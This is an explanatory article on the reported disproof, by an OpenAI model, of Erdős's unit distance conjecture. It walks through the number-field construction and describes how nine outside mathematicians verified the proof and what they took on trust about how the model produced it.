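# How nine outside mathematicians checked OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture

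## What is the unit distance problem?

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs of points that can be exactly one unit apart among n points in the plane. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed it in 1946 and conjectured that this number can grow only slightly faster than n. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its internal AI models had disproved the conjecture. The announcement came with a companion paper by nine outside mathematicians, Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), which contains a shorter proof that they had checked themselves and a signed comment from each of them.

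### From small cases to Erdős's grid

Mathematicians write u(n) for the largest possible number of unit-distance pairs among n points. Nine points in a row, each one unit from the next, form 8 such pairs, and nine points in a 3×3 grid with the same spacing form 12. If the grid is slanted until each square becomes a rhombus with a 60° angle, the short diagonals of the four rhombi also have length 1, which raises the count to 16.

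Exact values of u(n) soon become too hard to find, so mathematicians ask how fast u(n) grows. A row of n points spaced 1 apart gives n−1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives a little under 2n. Both counts grow linearly, so doubling the number of points roughly doubles the number of pairs.

Erdős found that shrinking a square grid can create more pairs of points at distance 1. Suppose neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart. A point five steps to the right is then one unit away, and so is a point three steps to the right and four steps up, because 3² + 4² = 5². Each point deep inside the grid now has 12 others at distance 1, up from four when the spacing was 1. A spacing of 1/√65 raises this to 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

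On a small grid, the finer spacing can give fewer pairs because its longer steps more often lead off the edge. The newsletter Understanding AI, in *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, compared the two spacings on a 16×16 grid, the size in OpenAI's own illustration. With spacing 1/5, steps of type (5,0) give 2 × 11 × 16 = 352 pairs and steps of type (3,4) give 4 × 13 × 12 = 624, or 976 in total. Spacing 1/√65 gives only 912. On a 36×36 grid, spacing 1/√65 gives more pairs than 1/5.

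| Grid spacing | Partners of an interior point | Pairs on 16×16 (256 points) | Pairs on 36×36 (1,296 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 480 | 2,520 |
| 1/5 | 12 | 976 | 6,456 |
| 1/√65 | 16 | 912 | 7,632 |
| 1/√325 | 24 | 24 | 6,984 |

So the best spacing depends on the size of the grid, and the question becomes how many partners each point can have when the grid is very large. *A proof of Erdős's lower bound for unit distances*, a ChatGPT write-up that the computer scientist Bill Gasarch linked to in a blog post, works this out by setting the spacing to 1/√m, where m is a whole number. If m is a product of k different primes that each leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, exactly 4·2^k pairs of whole numbers (a, b), counting signs and order, satisfy a² + b² = m. For m = 65 = 5 × 13, this gives 16 partners, as above. Multiplying 65 by the next such prime, 17, gives m = 1,105 and 32 partners.

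To limit the loss at the edge, keep m below n/100. No step then covers more than a tenth of the grid's side in either direction, and at least 81% of the points have their partner inside the grid. The remaining question is how many primes fit into m under that limit. The product of the first k suitable primes has a logarithm of about k log k, and this must stay below log n, so k can be about log n / log log n. The number of partners, which is proportional to 2^k, is therefore about n^(c/log log n) for some constant c, and the grid has at least

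n^(1 + c/log log n)

unit-distance pairs. The mathematician Terence Tao, on the blog What's new, in *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026), notes that c can be as close as one likes to log 2, or about 0.69.

This is only slightly faster than linear growth. With natural logarithms, log log n tends to infinity extremely slowly. It is about 5.4 when n is 10^100 and about 14.6 when n has a million digits. If c = log 2, the exponent is about 1.13 in the first case and 1.05 in the second, and it approaches 1 as n grows.

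### The upper bounds and the conjecture

Erdős also proved in 1946 that u(n) is at most a constant times n^(3/2). The proof uses only the fact that two different unit circles meet in at most two points, so any two points of the set have at most two common partners. A point with d partners is a common partner for d(d−1)/2 pairs of points. Adding these counts over all n points includes each pair at most twice, so the total is at most n(n−1), twice the number of pairs in the set. If a typical point has d partners, then nd²/2 is at most about n², so d is at most about √(2n), and the number of unit-distance pairs is at most of order n^(3/2).

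Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter lowered the exponent to 4/3 in 1984. László Székely later found a much shorter proof. He drew a unit circle around each of the n points and treated the arcs between consecutive points on each circle as the edges of a network. If the set has u unit-distance pairs, there are about 2u arcs. By the crossing lemma, a network drawn with n nodes and e edges has at least about e³/n² crossings once e is well above n. But n circles cross at most n(n−1) times, so u³/n² is at most about n², and u is at most about n^(4/3). Since 1984, mathematicians have improved only the constant factor in this bound.

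The exponent 4/3 in the upper bound is hard to improve for a reason Tao explains on his blog, What's new. He replaces the unit circle with a parabola, so that two points count as a pair when their vertical separation is the square of their horizontal separation. In a rectangular grid about n^(1/3) points wide and n^(2/3) points high, each point then has on the order of n^(1/3) partners, which gives on the order of n^(4/3) pairs. Any better upper bound for unit distances must therefore use some property of the circle that the parabola lacks.

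Erdős's unit distance conjecture says that u(n) is close to the bottom of this range, at n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) is a quantity that tends to 0 as n grows. This means that for every fixed ε above 0, u(n) is below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough. Gasarch's post on the blog Computational Complexity, *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), gives this version with ε. OpenAI's *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*, which contains the model's proof, attributes to Erdős the sharper guess that u(n) is at most n^(1 + C/log log n) for some constant C, which would make the grid optimal up to the value of the constant. The sharper version implies the weaker one because C/log log n eventually drops below any fixed ε, so a counterexample to the weaker version refutes both.

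To disprove the conjecture, one must show that for some fixed ε above 0, there are point sets of arbitrarily large size n with at least n^(1+ε) unit-distance pairs. ε may be tiny and the sets need not exist for every n, but finitely many sets are not enough. For example, a 16×16 grid has 256 points and 976 pairs, or about 256^1.24, but the exponent falls back towards 1 as the grid grows. The reference page *Erdős unit distance exponent* defines a single number, the limit superior of log u(n) / log n, which is roughly the largest exponent that keeps recurring as n goes to infinity. Erdős conjectured that this number equals 1. Before May 2026, mathematicians knew only that it lies between 1 and 4/3.

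The difference between small and large sets is also why nobody could have found a counterexample by experimenting with pictures. Understanding AI shows a pattern of 1,345 points, built similarly to the new construction, that has 5,916 unit-distance pairs, well short of the 7,632 on the slightly smaller square grid. Sawin (2026), one of the nine mathematicians, soon showed in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* that an exponent of 1.014 is possible. If c = log 2 is taken at face value, n^1.014 exceeds Erdős's formula only when n has more than 10^21 digits.

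### Why most experts believed the conjecture

Mathematicians believed the conjecture partly because nobody had improved on the growth rate of Erdős's grid in almost 80 years. Noga Alon writes in the companion paper that every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Erdős consistently held that the conjecture was true, and eventually offered $500 for a solution either way. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, thinks it likely that most of the effort went into proving the conjectured upper bound and little into seriously trying to disprove it. That would make the lack of a better construction weaker evidence for the conjecture than it seems.

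Tim Gowers describes another line of thought that turned out to be misleading. In the same 1946 paper, Erdős asked how few *different* distances n points can determine. A set of n points has n(n−1)/2 pairs, so if no single distance can occur more than n^(1+o(1)) times, there must be at least n^(1−o(1)) different distances. Larry Guth and Nets Katz proved, without assuming the unit distance conjecture, that there are always at least a constant times n/log n. Since this consequence of the conjecture was true, Gowers expected that someone would eventually prove the conjecture too, and he never thought of trying to disprove it. The inference is weak, because a false statement can have true consequences. Guth and Katz's theorem bounds the number of different distances, but it allows one particular distance to occur unusually often.

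The most technical evidence came from other ways of measuring distance. A norm is a rule that assigns a length to every vector, and it is determined by its unit ball, the set of vectors of length at most 1. For ordinary (Euclidean) distance in the plane, the unit ball is a round disc, but any bounded convex shape that is symmetric about the origin and has the origin in its interior also defines a norm. If the boundary of the shape contains a straight segment, the number of unit distances can be as large as a constant times n². The interesting cases are the norms whose unit balls have no straight segment in their boundary.

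Jiří Matoušek showed in 2011 that for most norms on the plane, the maximum number of unit distances among n points is at most of order n log n log log n. Alon, Bucić and Sauermann (2023), in *Unit and distinct distances in typical norms*, removed the log log n factor by showing that for a typical norm, n points in the plane have at most n log₂ n unit distances. Here "typical" means that the exceptions form a meagre set, which is a standard sense of being negligible in the space of all norms.

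Some growth of this kind occurs under every norm. Given k vectors of length 1 in general directions, the sums of their subsets form n = 2^k points. Two sums that differ by a single vector are one unit apart, so there are k·2^(k−1) = (n log₂ n)/2 unit-distance pairs. For k = 3, this gives 8 points and 12 pairs, like the corners and edges of a cube drawn on paper.

OpenAI cites these theorems as evidence for the conjecture, and n log₂ n is far below n^(1+ε), but ordinary distance was already known to be untypical, which weakens the evidence. The proof for typical norms shows that a set with too many unit distances must have many relations with rational coefficients among its unit vectors, and that most norms have few such relations. Ordinary distance has many. For example, the unit vector (3/5, 4/5) is a rational combination of the unit vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Erdős's grid relies on these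 relations, and for large n it has more than n log₂ n unit distances, by a factor that grows with n. Pavel Valtr had also constructed a norm whose unit ball has no straight segments on its boundary and for which the number of unit distances reaches order n^(4/3), so the conjectured bound fails for some norms. The norm results did not determine how many unit distances the special arithmetic of the circle allows.

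### The arithmetic inside the grid

That arithmetic is easiest to see with complex numbers. The point (a, b) corresponds to the number a+bi, where i is the square root of −1. The grid points with spacing 1 then correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a+bi where a and b are integers. Two points are one unit apart exactly when their difference has absolute value 1, so the task is to find many complex numbers of absolute value 1 that are differences between points in a single set that is not too large.

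The number 5 is prime among the ordinary integers, but among the Gaussian integers it factors:

5 = (2+i)(2−i).

The two factors are mirror images, or complex conjugates, and so have the same absolute value. Their quotient must have absolute value 1. Working it out gives

(2+i)/(2−i) = (2+i)²/5 = (3+4i)/5.

The quotient (3+4i)/5 is the step of three to the right and four up on the grid with spacing 1/5. Its denominator, 5, determines how fine the grid has to be to contain it. Multiplying each of the three numbers 1, (3+4i)/5 and its inverse (3−4i)/5 by 1, i, −1 and −i gives 3 × 4 = 12 numbers of absolute value 1, which are the 12 partners from the table.

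Taking higher powers of the same quotient adds few such numbers. OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Solution to the Unit Distance Problem*, an edited version of the text the model produced while working, points out that a denominator of 5^m allows only 4(2m+1) of them. New primes help much more, because each one multiplies the count. Using 5 and 13 together, with denominator 65, gives 3 × 3 × 4 = 36.

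The Gaussian integers belong to the field Q(i), which consists of all numbers a+bi with a and b rational. Q(i) is an example of a **number field**, a field formed by extending the rational numbers with finitely many roots of polynomials with rational coefficients. The degree of a number field is its dimension over the rationals. Q(i) has degree 2 because each element has two rational coordinates, a and b. Each number field has a **ring of integers**, analogous to the whole numbers within the rationals. It consists of the elements that are roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients and leading coefficient 1. The ring of integers of Q(i) is the Gaussian integers.

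Gaussian integers factor into primes in essentially one way, as whole numbers do, but the integers of many other fields do not. Among the numbers a+b√−5 with a and b whole, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1+√−5)(1−√−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further. Number theorists recover unique factorization by factoring ideals instead of numbers. An ideal is a set of integers of the field that is closed under addition and under multiplication by any integer of the field. The simplest example is the set of all multiples of a single number. Every nonzero ideal is a product of **prime ideals** in exactly one way, apart from the order.

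A **split prime** is an ordinary prime that factors into as many distinct prime ideals as the degree of the field allows. In Q(i), 5 splits into two, and so does every prime that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4. The prime 3 does not factor at all in Q(i). The construction uses split primes because they supply the conjugate pairs needed to form quotients.

A point in the plane has to be an actual number, but some ideals are not the multiples of any single number. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one of them by a number from the field gives the other. The **class number** counts the classes, and it equals 1 exactly when unique factorization holds. The field Q(√−5) has class number 2. There the prime 3 splits into two conjugate prime ideals. No number a+b√−5 with whole a and b generates either one, because a² + 5b² is never 3. But the two ideals are in the same class,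 so their quotient corresponds to a number. Dividing them in one order gives (2−√−5)/3, whose absolute value is √(4+5)/3 = 1. When the class number is large, fewer combinations of ideals fall into the same class, so fewer yield usable numbers.

The remaining term, **complex embedding**, means a way to place a field inside the complex numbers while preserving addition and multiplication. It matters only for fields larger than Q(i). For example, adding √2 to Q(i) gives a field of degree 4. This field has more than one embedding because √2 and −√2 are both roots of x² − 2 and are algebraically interchangeable. It has four in total, or two if each pair of mirror images is counted once.

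In this field the prime 17 splits into four prime ideals, which form two conjugate pairs. One pair comes from the numbers 1+√2+i√2 and 1+√2−i√2, and their quotient is

(−3+8√2 + (12+2√2)i)/17.

Its absolute value is 1. Replacing √2 with −√2 throughout moves the number to a different point on the plane but leaves its absolute value at 1. This is a special feature of CM fields, which include every field made by adding i to a field whose embeddings are all real. In many other number fields, a number can have absolute value 1 in one embedding and a very large absolute value in another.

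With two conjugate pairs instead of one, the prime 17 yields 3 × 3 × 8 = 72 numbers of absolute value 1 with denominator 17, compared with 12 in Q(i). The factor 8 is the number of roots of unity in the field. But the larger field also makes it harder to keep the point set small, because its integers do not form a grid in the plane. For example, √2−1, about 0.414, is an integer of the field, and so are all its powers. These shrink towards 0, so even a tiny disc contains infinitely many integers of the field. In the other embedding, √2−1 becomes −√2−1, about −2.414, and its powers grow without limit in absolute value. To get finitely many points, one has to restrict their size in every embedding at once, and the number of points that remain grows exponentially with the degree of the field.

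Erdős's grid construction uses the single field Q(i) and multiplies together more and more primes. The model's construction fixes the set of primes and instead lets the degree of the field go to infinity, along a tower of fields in which the class number and the number of points do not grow too quickly.

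## How did the proof reach the nine mathematicians, and what did they check?

Before any outside mathematician saw the model's proof, an AI grader assessed it, OpenAI's mathematicians searched it for errors, and OpenAI staff rewrote it with AI's help. OpenAI gives the order of events in the "Statement on AI Use" in *Planar Point Sets with Many Unit Distances*. Three of its researchers, Alexander Wei, Hongxun Wu and Lijie Chen, added details in the OpenAI Podcast episode *How a reasoning model cracked an 80-year-old math problem*.

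### From the prompt to the draft

Wei, Wu and Chen tried two internal models on a selection of Erdős problems to find out how hard a problem OpenAI's newest models could solve. The model behind the published proof is general-purpose. According to OpenAI's announcement, nobody had trained it specifically for mathematics or prepared it for this problem. It could browse the web and run Python code, much like OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Chen recalls that it first used the web to look up "unit" in the Cambridge Dictionary.

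An AI had written the prompt, which OpenAI reprints in full. It defines the problem and states the sharper form of Erdős's conjecture, the upper bound n^(1+C/log log n). A complete solution had to prove either that some constant C works for all large n or that no constant does. The prompt favors neither outcome and does not mention number fields or any other method. Its last paragraph excludes partial results, such as an upper bound of n^(4/3−ε), although OpenAI adds that mathematicians would regard such a bound as a major advance. This paragraph may have kept the model from stopping at a weaker theorem.

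The model refuted both the sharper and the weaker forms of the conjecture, which was more than the prompt required. A construction whose exponent still fell towards 1 could have been enough to refute the sharper form.

OpenAI then ran the answer through an automated grading pipeline, which rated the proof correct with high confidence. The paper does not explain how the pipeline works or how often it accepts a wrong proof. The researchers also took the proof to Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke, two mathematicians at OpenAI, who at first thought it could not be right because the problem was so well known. Wei also expected them to find a bug. On the OpenAI Podcast, one of the researchers recalls that Sawhney initially called the proof definitely wrong, probably after five or ten minutes, and later put the chance that it was correct at 50%. After about a day, Sawhney and Sellke still had not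 found a mistake and were becoming convinced.

OpenAI sent a draft to outside mathematicians only after this internal check and a round of AI-assisted rewriting. The published paper is a later version, which people edited to add references and explanations and to reorganize the proofs. OpenAI is its only listed author. Gasarch suggested on the blog Computational Complexity that Chen, Sellke and Sawhney should perhaps have been authors. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, replied that the whole company had contributed to the result and that it would be wrong to single out the people who worked on the last stage.

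### Less than two weeks of outside checking

The whole process probably took about two weeks. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, published the day after the announcement, puts the model's run two weeks earlier, around 7 May. The companion paper cites Bloom's web page on the unit distance problem, with an access date of 9 May. If one of the nine looked up the page while working on the companion paper, the proof had reached outsiders within a few days of the run. But a single access date is weak evidence, because authors often copy references from one document to another.

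The personal comments fit this timing. Bloom had put the problem on a list of "Top 10 Erdős Problems" on 16 April and was surprised to see it solved a month later. Litt writes that Sellke and Sawhney asked for a check of the proof's correctness, and that he then spent much of "the following weekend", one of only two between 7 and 20 May, thinking about possible improvements.

Gowers heard about the result from Bubeck on a Zoom call late one afternoon, but mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. The next morning he and the other eight received an email about the result, and he realized that it was a disproof. Before the announcement, the group read the proof, found a shorter one and wrote their comments.

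### What each of the nine could judge

Among Alon and colleagues, some knew the unit distance problem well and others knew the number theory used in the proof, but few knew both.

| Mathematician | Earlier contact with the problem | Relevant expertise or role |
|---|---|---|
| Noga Alon | Heard Erdős lecture on it; co-wrote the 2023 paper on typical norms | Leading combinatorialist |
| Thomas Bloom | Runs the website on Erdős's problems | Knows the problem's history |
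| Tim Gowers | Had thought about it a little, never about disproving it | Fields medallist; reports too little background in algebraic number theory for a detailed assessment |
| Daniel Litt | Had seen the statement on Bloom's website | Knows class field towers; checked the proof for OpenAI |
| Will Sawin | Mentions none | Simplified the proof and later found a much larger exponent |
| Arul Shankar | None | Number theorist |
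| Jacob Tsimerman | Had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields | Knew the difficulties of this kind of construction |
| Victor Wang | Had heard lectures on it and on distinct distances over ten years earlier | Comments on the number theory and on the checking itself |
| Melanie Matchett Wood | None | Recognized closely related ideas in the number theory literature |

Knowledge of number theory mattered more for checking the proof than knowledge of the unit distance problem. The model's construction uses class field towers, which are infinite sequences of ever larger number fields, each containing the one before. Suitable towers exist by theorems from the 1960s, but a reader has to know exactly what those theorems guarantee and whether the model met their conditions. A specialist in discrete geometry could easily miss a mistake in this step. The remaining steps are mostly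 counting arguments, which more of the nine could follow without help.

This is why OpenAI approached Litt, who knew little about the history of the unit distance problem but was familiar with the towers. Litt became convinced fairly quickly that the proof was correct. Sawin must also have read it closely, because he noticed that a single split prime could replace the many that the model had used. Tsimerman had tried a related construction, using number fields whose degree stays bounded, and had considered letting the degree grow. He lists the choices that anyone attempting this has to get right, such as the size of the primes and how much splitting to require.

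Neither Gowers nor Alon describes checking individual steps of the proof. Gowers discusses what the result shows about AI and leaves the details to others. He consulted Sawin to estimate how much help an expert would have needed to find the argument. Alon praises the construction and its analysis but writes mainly about the importance of the problem.

All nine signed the companion paper, whose abstract calls its proof "human-verified", but the paper does not record who checked which part. Wang writes that the verification went relatively smoothly because the complete argument takes only a few pages and needs no more than one or two semesters of graduate algebraic number theory. He thinks the participants might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer argument. The nine signatures are good evidence that several competent people checked the proof, but not that all nine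 independently reviewed it line by line. Computer checks in the proof language Lean came later.

### Which version they read

The nine worked from a revised text. Alon and colleagues explain in the first footnote of the companion paper that "AI proof" and "GPT proof" both refer to one file. An internal OpenAI model generated its mathematics "in one shot", and people then used Codex to improve the exposition. This agrees with OpenAI's account of sending out a draft after AI-assisted rewriting.

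Scientific American reports that no outside expert had seen the AI's original output, only an edited version of its train of thought. OpenAI's paper, published a day earlier, reproduces the model's final response word for word, as it stood before any grading or rewriting. Both can be true if the magazine meant the model's full chain of thought, which OpenAI has published only in shortened form. OpenAI calls this version "abridged" in its announcement and a "rewritten summary" in the document itself.

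The nine probably had this rewritten version or something very close to it, because their paper quotes a passage from the chain of thought that ends "Number fields deserve a closer look", and the same wording appears in the document that OpenAI released. If so, they were limited in what they could learn about how the model found the proof. Shankar observes that a significant majority of the model's thoughts were attempts to build a counterexample. He attributes this to good intuition, a willingness to try long shots, a predisposition towards constructions, or some mixture of these. But the rewriting may have changed the proportions, for example by removing many failed attempts to prove the conjecture.

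The rewriting matters much less for the proof itself, because anyone can now compare the model's final response with the polished version. The response, about three pages long, has the same main steps as OpenAI's longer exposition and matches the nine mathematicians' description of the argument they read. For instance, the model built its tower from extensions whose degrees are powers of 3, and the nine remark that they do not know why it chose these over powers of 2, which are slightly simpler to write down.

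The two published texts differ slightly. The model set the number of split primes at about d²/100, where d is the number of generators of the Galois group that controls the tower. OpenAI's exposition uses (ℓ−1)²/100, where ℓ is the number of primes used to build the starting field and ℓ−1 is a lower bound for d. The proof works with either choice. The comparison supports the footnote's claim that the model did the mathematics and people refined the exposition, although the draft that the nine received falls somewhere between the two published texts.

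### What they could confirm and what they took on trust

The nine could judge from the text alone whether the conjecture is false and whether the model's proof of this is correct. Their own shorter proof shows that the conjecture is false even if the model's version contains an error. Litt reports having checked the model's solution, and Bloom calls the original proof "completely valid". OpenAI also states that the outside readers who confirmed the proof included several experts in number theory. OpenAI has published the model's response, so later readers can check it themselves.

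Checking the proof could not show the nine whether OpenAI's account of the model's run was accurate, because a proof does not show how it was obtained. OpenAI states that its model solved the problem "in a completely automated fashion". The model was internal, so outsiders could not enter the same prompt themselves. The nine repeat that the model produced the mathematics in one shot, but none of them describes watching the run or inspecting its records.

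"One shot" could also mislead readers about how many attempts OpenAI made. The phrase most naturally means that the proof came from one prompt, with no further human guidance, but the model may have had other tries. Chen says on the OpenAI Podcast that the team was testing two models and that both Chen and Wu saw correct solutions, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Success from a single prompt is plausible, since in OpenAI's later tests the model solved the problem about half the time when it had enough computing time.

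The printed prompt contains no hints, so any hint would have to come from instructions that OpenAI left out. The model could read published mathematics online, but nobody had published a solution. The podcast's host notes that the public model GPT-5.5 also solved the problem after the announcement. This is further evidence that such models can find the argument, but weaker evidence about the original run, because the researchers say that the later efforts involved more structure or steering, and by then the people doing the steering could know that a counterexample existed.

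Under Gasarch's post on Computational Complexity, one commenter disputed OpenAI's account, insisting that the company must have prompted the system many times and tuned it after each failure. The commenter argued from how companies usually conduct such experiments and offered no evidence about this run. Another commenter pointed to the published prompt and to OpenAI's statement that the process was fully automated, a reply that depended on OpenAI's own description.

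Gasarch trusts Alon and colleagues, so he called the proof "AI-generated" rather than "AI-assisted", the term the AI critic Gary Marcus prefers. Their expertise is a good reason to trust them about the mathematics, but they were relaying what OpenAI had told them about how much the model did alone. Nothing in the published record contradicts OpenAI's account, but the company has the most to gain from it.

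### The terms of the arrangement

OpenAI approached the mathematicians privately and, according to Understanding AI, gave them early access to the result. Scientific American reports that OpenAI asked for their comments but was not directly involved in writing them. It also says that Litt, whom OpenAI consulted to verify the proof, is not involved with the company.

Neither the companion paper nor the announcement states whether OpenAI paid anyone for the checking or asked for confidentiality. The acknowledgements list research grants and fellowships from public agencies and private foundations, including support from the Astera Foundation for Gowers's work on automatic theorem proving, but OpenAI is not among the funders. That does not rule out a fee, because mathematicians usually use acknowledgements to credit research grants, not consulting work. Some understanding about confidentiality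 seems likely, given the private approach and the release of both papers on the day of the announcement.

The comments OpenAI chose to quote in its announcement are largely favourable. The companion paper also includes Wood's criticism that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite earlier work, and Wang's doubts about AI companies using mathematicians' research. OpenAI released these criticisms along with the praise, which is consistent with the report that it did not control what the nine wrote.

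## How does the model's own proof work?

The model's proof replaces the Gaussian field Q(i) with larger and larger fields K = L(i). Here L is a totally real number field, meaning that every embedding of L into the complex numbers has only real values. The degree f of L grows without limit, while the same t ordinary primes q₁, …, q_t split completely in every L. Erdős's grid corresponds to L = Q, where f = 1.

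On What's new, Tao uses a rough calculation to show why it helps to let the degree grow. Suppose the split primes all have size about T. In the ideal case, the point set has about n = T^(tf) points, and each point has about 2^(tf) partners at distance 1, which is about n^(log 2/log T). When f is 1, a larger set requires more primes, so T has to grow and the exponent falls towards 0. If f grows instead, t and T can stay fixed, and the exponent does not change. For primes near 100, it would be about 0.15.

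Unique factorization usually fails in actual fields, though, and if the class number grows too fast with the degree, it can cancel the whole gain. Arul Shankar remarks in the paper by Alon and colleagues that number theorists often fix a prime and vary the field, but much less often let the degree grow along a tower. OpenAI's exposition first assumes that suitable fields exist, derives the point sets from them, and constructs the fields at the end.

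### Many numbers of absolute value 1

Each prime q on the list splits completely in L, so it factors there into f prime ideals. Because q leaves remainder 1 when divided by 4, −1 has a square root modulo q, and each of these ideals splits into a conjugate pair in K, just as 5 splits in Q(i). So K has f conjugate pairs of prime ideals for each of the t primes, or tf pairs in all.

Now choose one ideal from each pair and multiply the choices together. There are 2^(tf) ways to choose, and they give 2^(tf) different ideals. These ideals fall into at most h(K) classes, where h(K) is the class number of K. By the pigeonhole principle, some class contains at least

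2^(tf) / h(K)

of them. Fix one ideal A in that class. For every ideal B in the same class, the quotient B/A consists of the multiples of a single number α in K.

The number α need not have absolute value 1. If c(α) is its complex conjugate, the product α·c(α) is a unit of L, which means that both it and its inverse are integers of L. The only positive unit among the ordinary whole numbers is 1, but larger fields have others. In Q(√2), for example, 3+2√2 is a unit with inverse 3−2√2. If α·c(α) were 3+2√2, then α would have absolute value 2.41 in one embedding and 0.41 in the other. The model avoids this problem by using

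u = α / c(α).

Like (2+i)/(2−i), u has absolute value 1, and because K is a CM field, this holds in every embedding.

The primes 5 and 13 in Q(i) make a small example, with f = 1 and t = 2. The numbers 2+i and 2−i generate one pair of prime ideals, and 3+2i and 3−2i generate the other, which gives four products. The class number is 1, so all four are in the same class. If (2−i)(3−2i) generates A, the four values of u are

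1, (−7+24i)/25, (−119+120i)/169 and (−2047−3696i)/4225.

All four have absolute value 1, and multiplying any of them by 4225 = (5 × 13)² gives a Gaussian integer. In general, the common denominator is D = (q₁q₂⋯q_t)², which does not depend on f. Different ideals B give different numbers u, because the prime factorization of u determines which choices distinguish B from A.

Suppose that h(K) is at most H^f, where the constant H is the same for every field in the sequence. The set U of these numbers then has at least e^(γf) elements, where

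γ = t log 2 − log H.

The construction works only if γ is positive, that is, if 2^t is larger than H.

Sawin explains in geometric terms why so many numbers can share an absolute value. The squared length of an element of K lies in L, which has half the degree of K and so, intuitively, fewer elements. Many elements of K can therefore have the same squared length. Alon and colleagues restate the result without geometry. Along the tower, the number of ways to write a fixed whole number 4D² as x² + y², with x and y integers of L, grows exponentially with f. In any single field, this number grows more slowly than every fixed power of D.

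### From the numbers to points in the plane

The elements of U are steps of length 1, and the next task is to find a finite set in which many pairs of points differ by one of these steps. For Q(i), a large square grid is enough. In a larger field, even a tiny disc contains infinitely many integers, as in the earlier example with the powers of √2−1.

The model therefore describes each number by f of its embeddings at once, one from each pair of mirror images. A number in K becomes a point with f complex coordinates. For instance, the number

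(−3+8√2 + (12+2√2)i)/17

in Q(i, √2) becomes the pair (0.489+0.872i, −0.842+0.540i). The numbers that become integers of K when multiplied by D form a lattice in this larger space, a regularly repeating grid with only finitely many points in any bounded region. The number √2−1 becomes (0.414, −2.414).

To get a finite set, the model keeps only the points whose coordinates all lie in a disc of radius R. If R is 10, the set contains √2−1 and its square but no higher power.

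Adding an element of U moves every coordinate by a distance of exactly 1, which pushes some points out of the window. In a single coordinate, the fraction ρ of the disc that stays inside is the overlap of two discs of radius R whose centres are 1 apart, divided by the area of one disc. This is about 0.936 for R = 10 and 0.994 for R = 100. A point has to stay inside in all f coordinates, so the fraction of the window that stays inside is ρ^f. When f is 100, this is 0.14% for R = 10 and 53% for R = 100.

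The loss is exponential in f for every R, but a larger R slows it down. The proof uses an R large enough that ρ > e^(−γ/2). The loss then cancels less than half of the exponent in e^(γf), and the same R works for every f.

These fractions describe volumes, and a particular window may contain more or fewer lattice points than its volume predicts, so the model averages over all shifts of the lattice. The average number of points in the window is the window's volume divided by the volume of one lattice cell. The average number of ordered pairs (x, x+u) inside the window, with u in U, is the size of U times the overlap volume, divided by the same cell volume. Dividing the second average by the first cancels the cell volume and leaves at least e^(γf/2) pairs per point. At least one shift must therefore give at least this many pairs per point. The argument does not identify that shift, but the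 theorem only requires that one exists.

The points still have f complex coordinates, but the problem is about the plane, so the model keeps only the first coordinate. Distinct points remain distinct. If two points had the same first coordinate, the first embedding would send their difference, a number in K, to 0. An embedding preserves multiplication, and every nonzero number in K has an inverse, so only 0 can go to 0. The difference is therefore 0, and the two points are the same.

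The unit distances also survive. The first coordinates of x and x+u differ by the first coordinate of u, which has absolute value 1, so the two projected points are exactly one unit apart. The average counted ordered pairs, and each pair of points has two orders. If the set has n points, it therefore has at least

½ · n · e^(γf/2)

unit-distance pairs. Erdős's grid needs no projection because its lattice already lies in the plane.

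### Why the gain is a power of n

The conjecture compares the number of pairs with n, so the factor e^(γf/2) is useful only if n is not too large compared with f. The model bounds n with a packing argument. Multiplying the difference between two different points of the set by D gives a nonzero integer of K. The product of this integer's absolute values in the f chosen embeddings is at least 1, because the square of that product is a nonzero whole number. At least one of the absolute values is therefore at least 1, so the two points differ by at least 1/D in some coordinate.

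Now surround each point with a small copy of the window, a product of f discs of radius 1/(2D). These copies do not overlap, and they all fit inside a window of radius R + 1/(2D). Comparing volumes gives

n ≤ (1 + 2RD)^(2f) ≤ (4RD)^(2f) = e^(Bf), with B = 2 log(4RD).

So f is at least (log n)/B, and the factor e^(γf/2) is at least n^(γ/(2B)). The number of unit-distance pairs is at least ½ · n^(1+γ/(2B)). To absorb the ½, the model halves the gain in the exponent and sets

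δ = γ/(4B).

For large n, the set then has at least n^(1+δ) unit-distance pairs. The sets become arbitrarily large because n points have fewer than n² ordered pairs, and at least n·e^(γf/2) of these are of the required kind, so n is at least e^(γf/2).

The split primes may be enormous, because the theorem that later supplies them sets no useful limit on their size. Their size affects D, and therefore B, but not γ, which depends only on how many primes there are. Larger primes make δ smaller but never 0. The model did not give δ a numerical value.

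OpenAI adds that the same sets refute a stronger conjecture from a 1997 paper by Erdős and Peter Fishburn. The conjecture is that if every point in a set of n points has at least k others at one common distance from it, then k is at most n^(o(1)), even if that distance varies from point to point. In the new sets, the average point has at least a fixed positive power of n others at distance 1, so removing the points with few such neighbors leaves a smaller set in which every point has many.

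### Fields that grow without becoming too sparse

The argument so far requires infinitely many totally real fields in which the same t primes split completely. The fields' class numbers must also grow at most exponentially with the degree, at a rate low enough for the contribution from the split primes to exceed it.

The class number is hard to compute directly, but the discriminant gives an upper bound for it. The discriminant of a field is a whole number that measures how widely the field's integers are spaced when all embeddings are used as coordinates. To compare fields of different degrees, we use the **root discriminant**, which is |discriminant|^(1/degree). Q(i) has discriminant −4 and degree 2, so its root discriminant is 2.

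Hermann Minkowski proved that every ideal class contains an ideal whose size is below a bound that depends on the discriminant. The number of classes, called the class number, is therefore at most the number of ideals below that bound. If the root discriminant stays bounded as the degree grows, the class number is at most exponential in the degree, as required.

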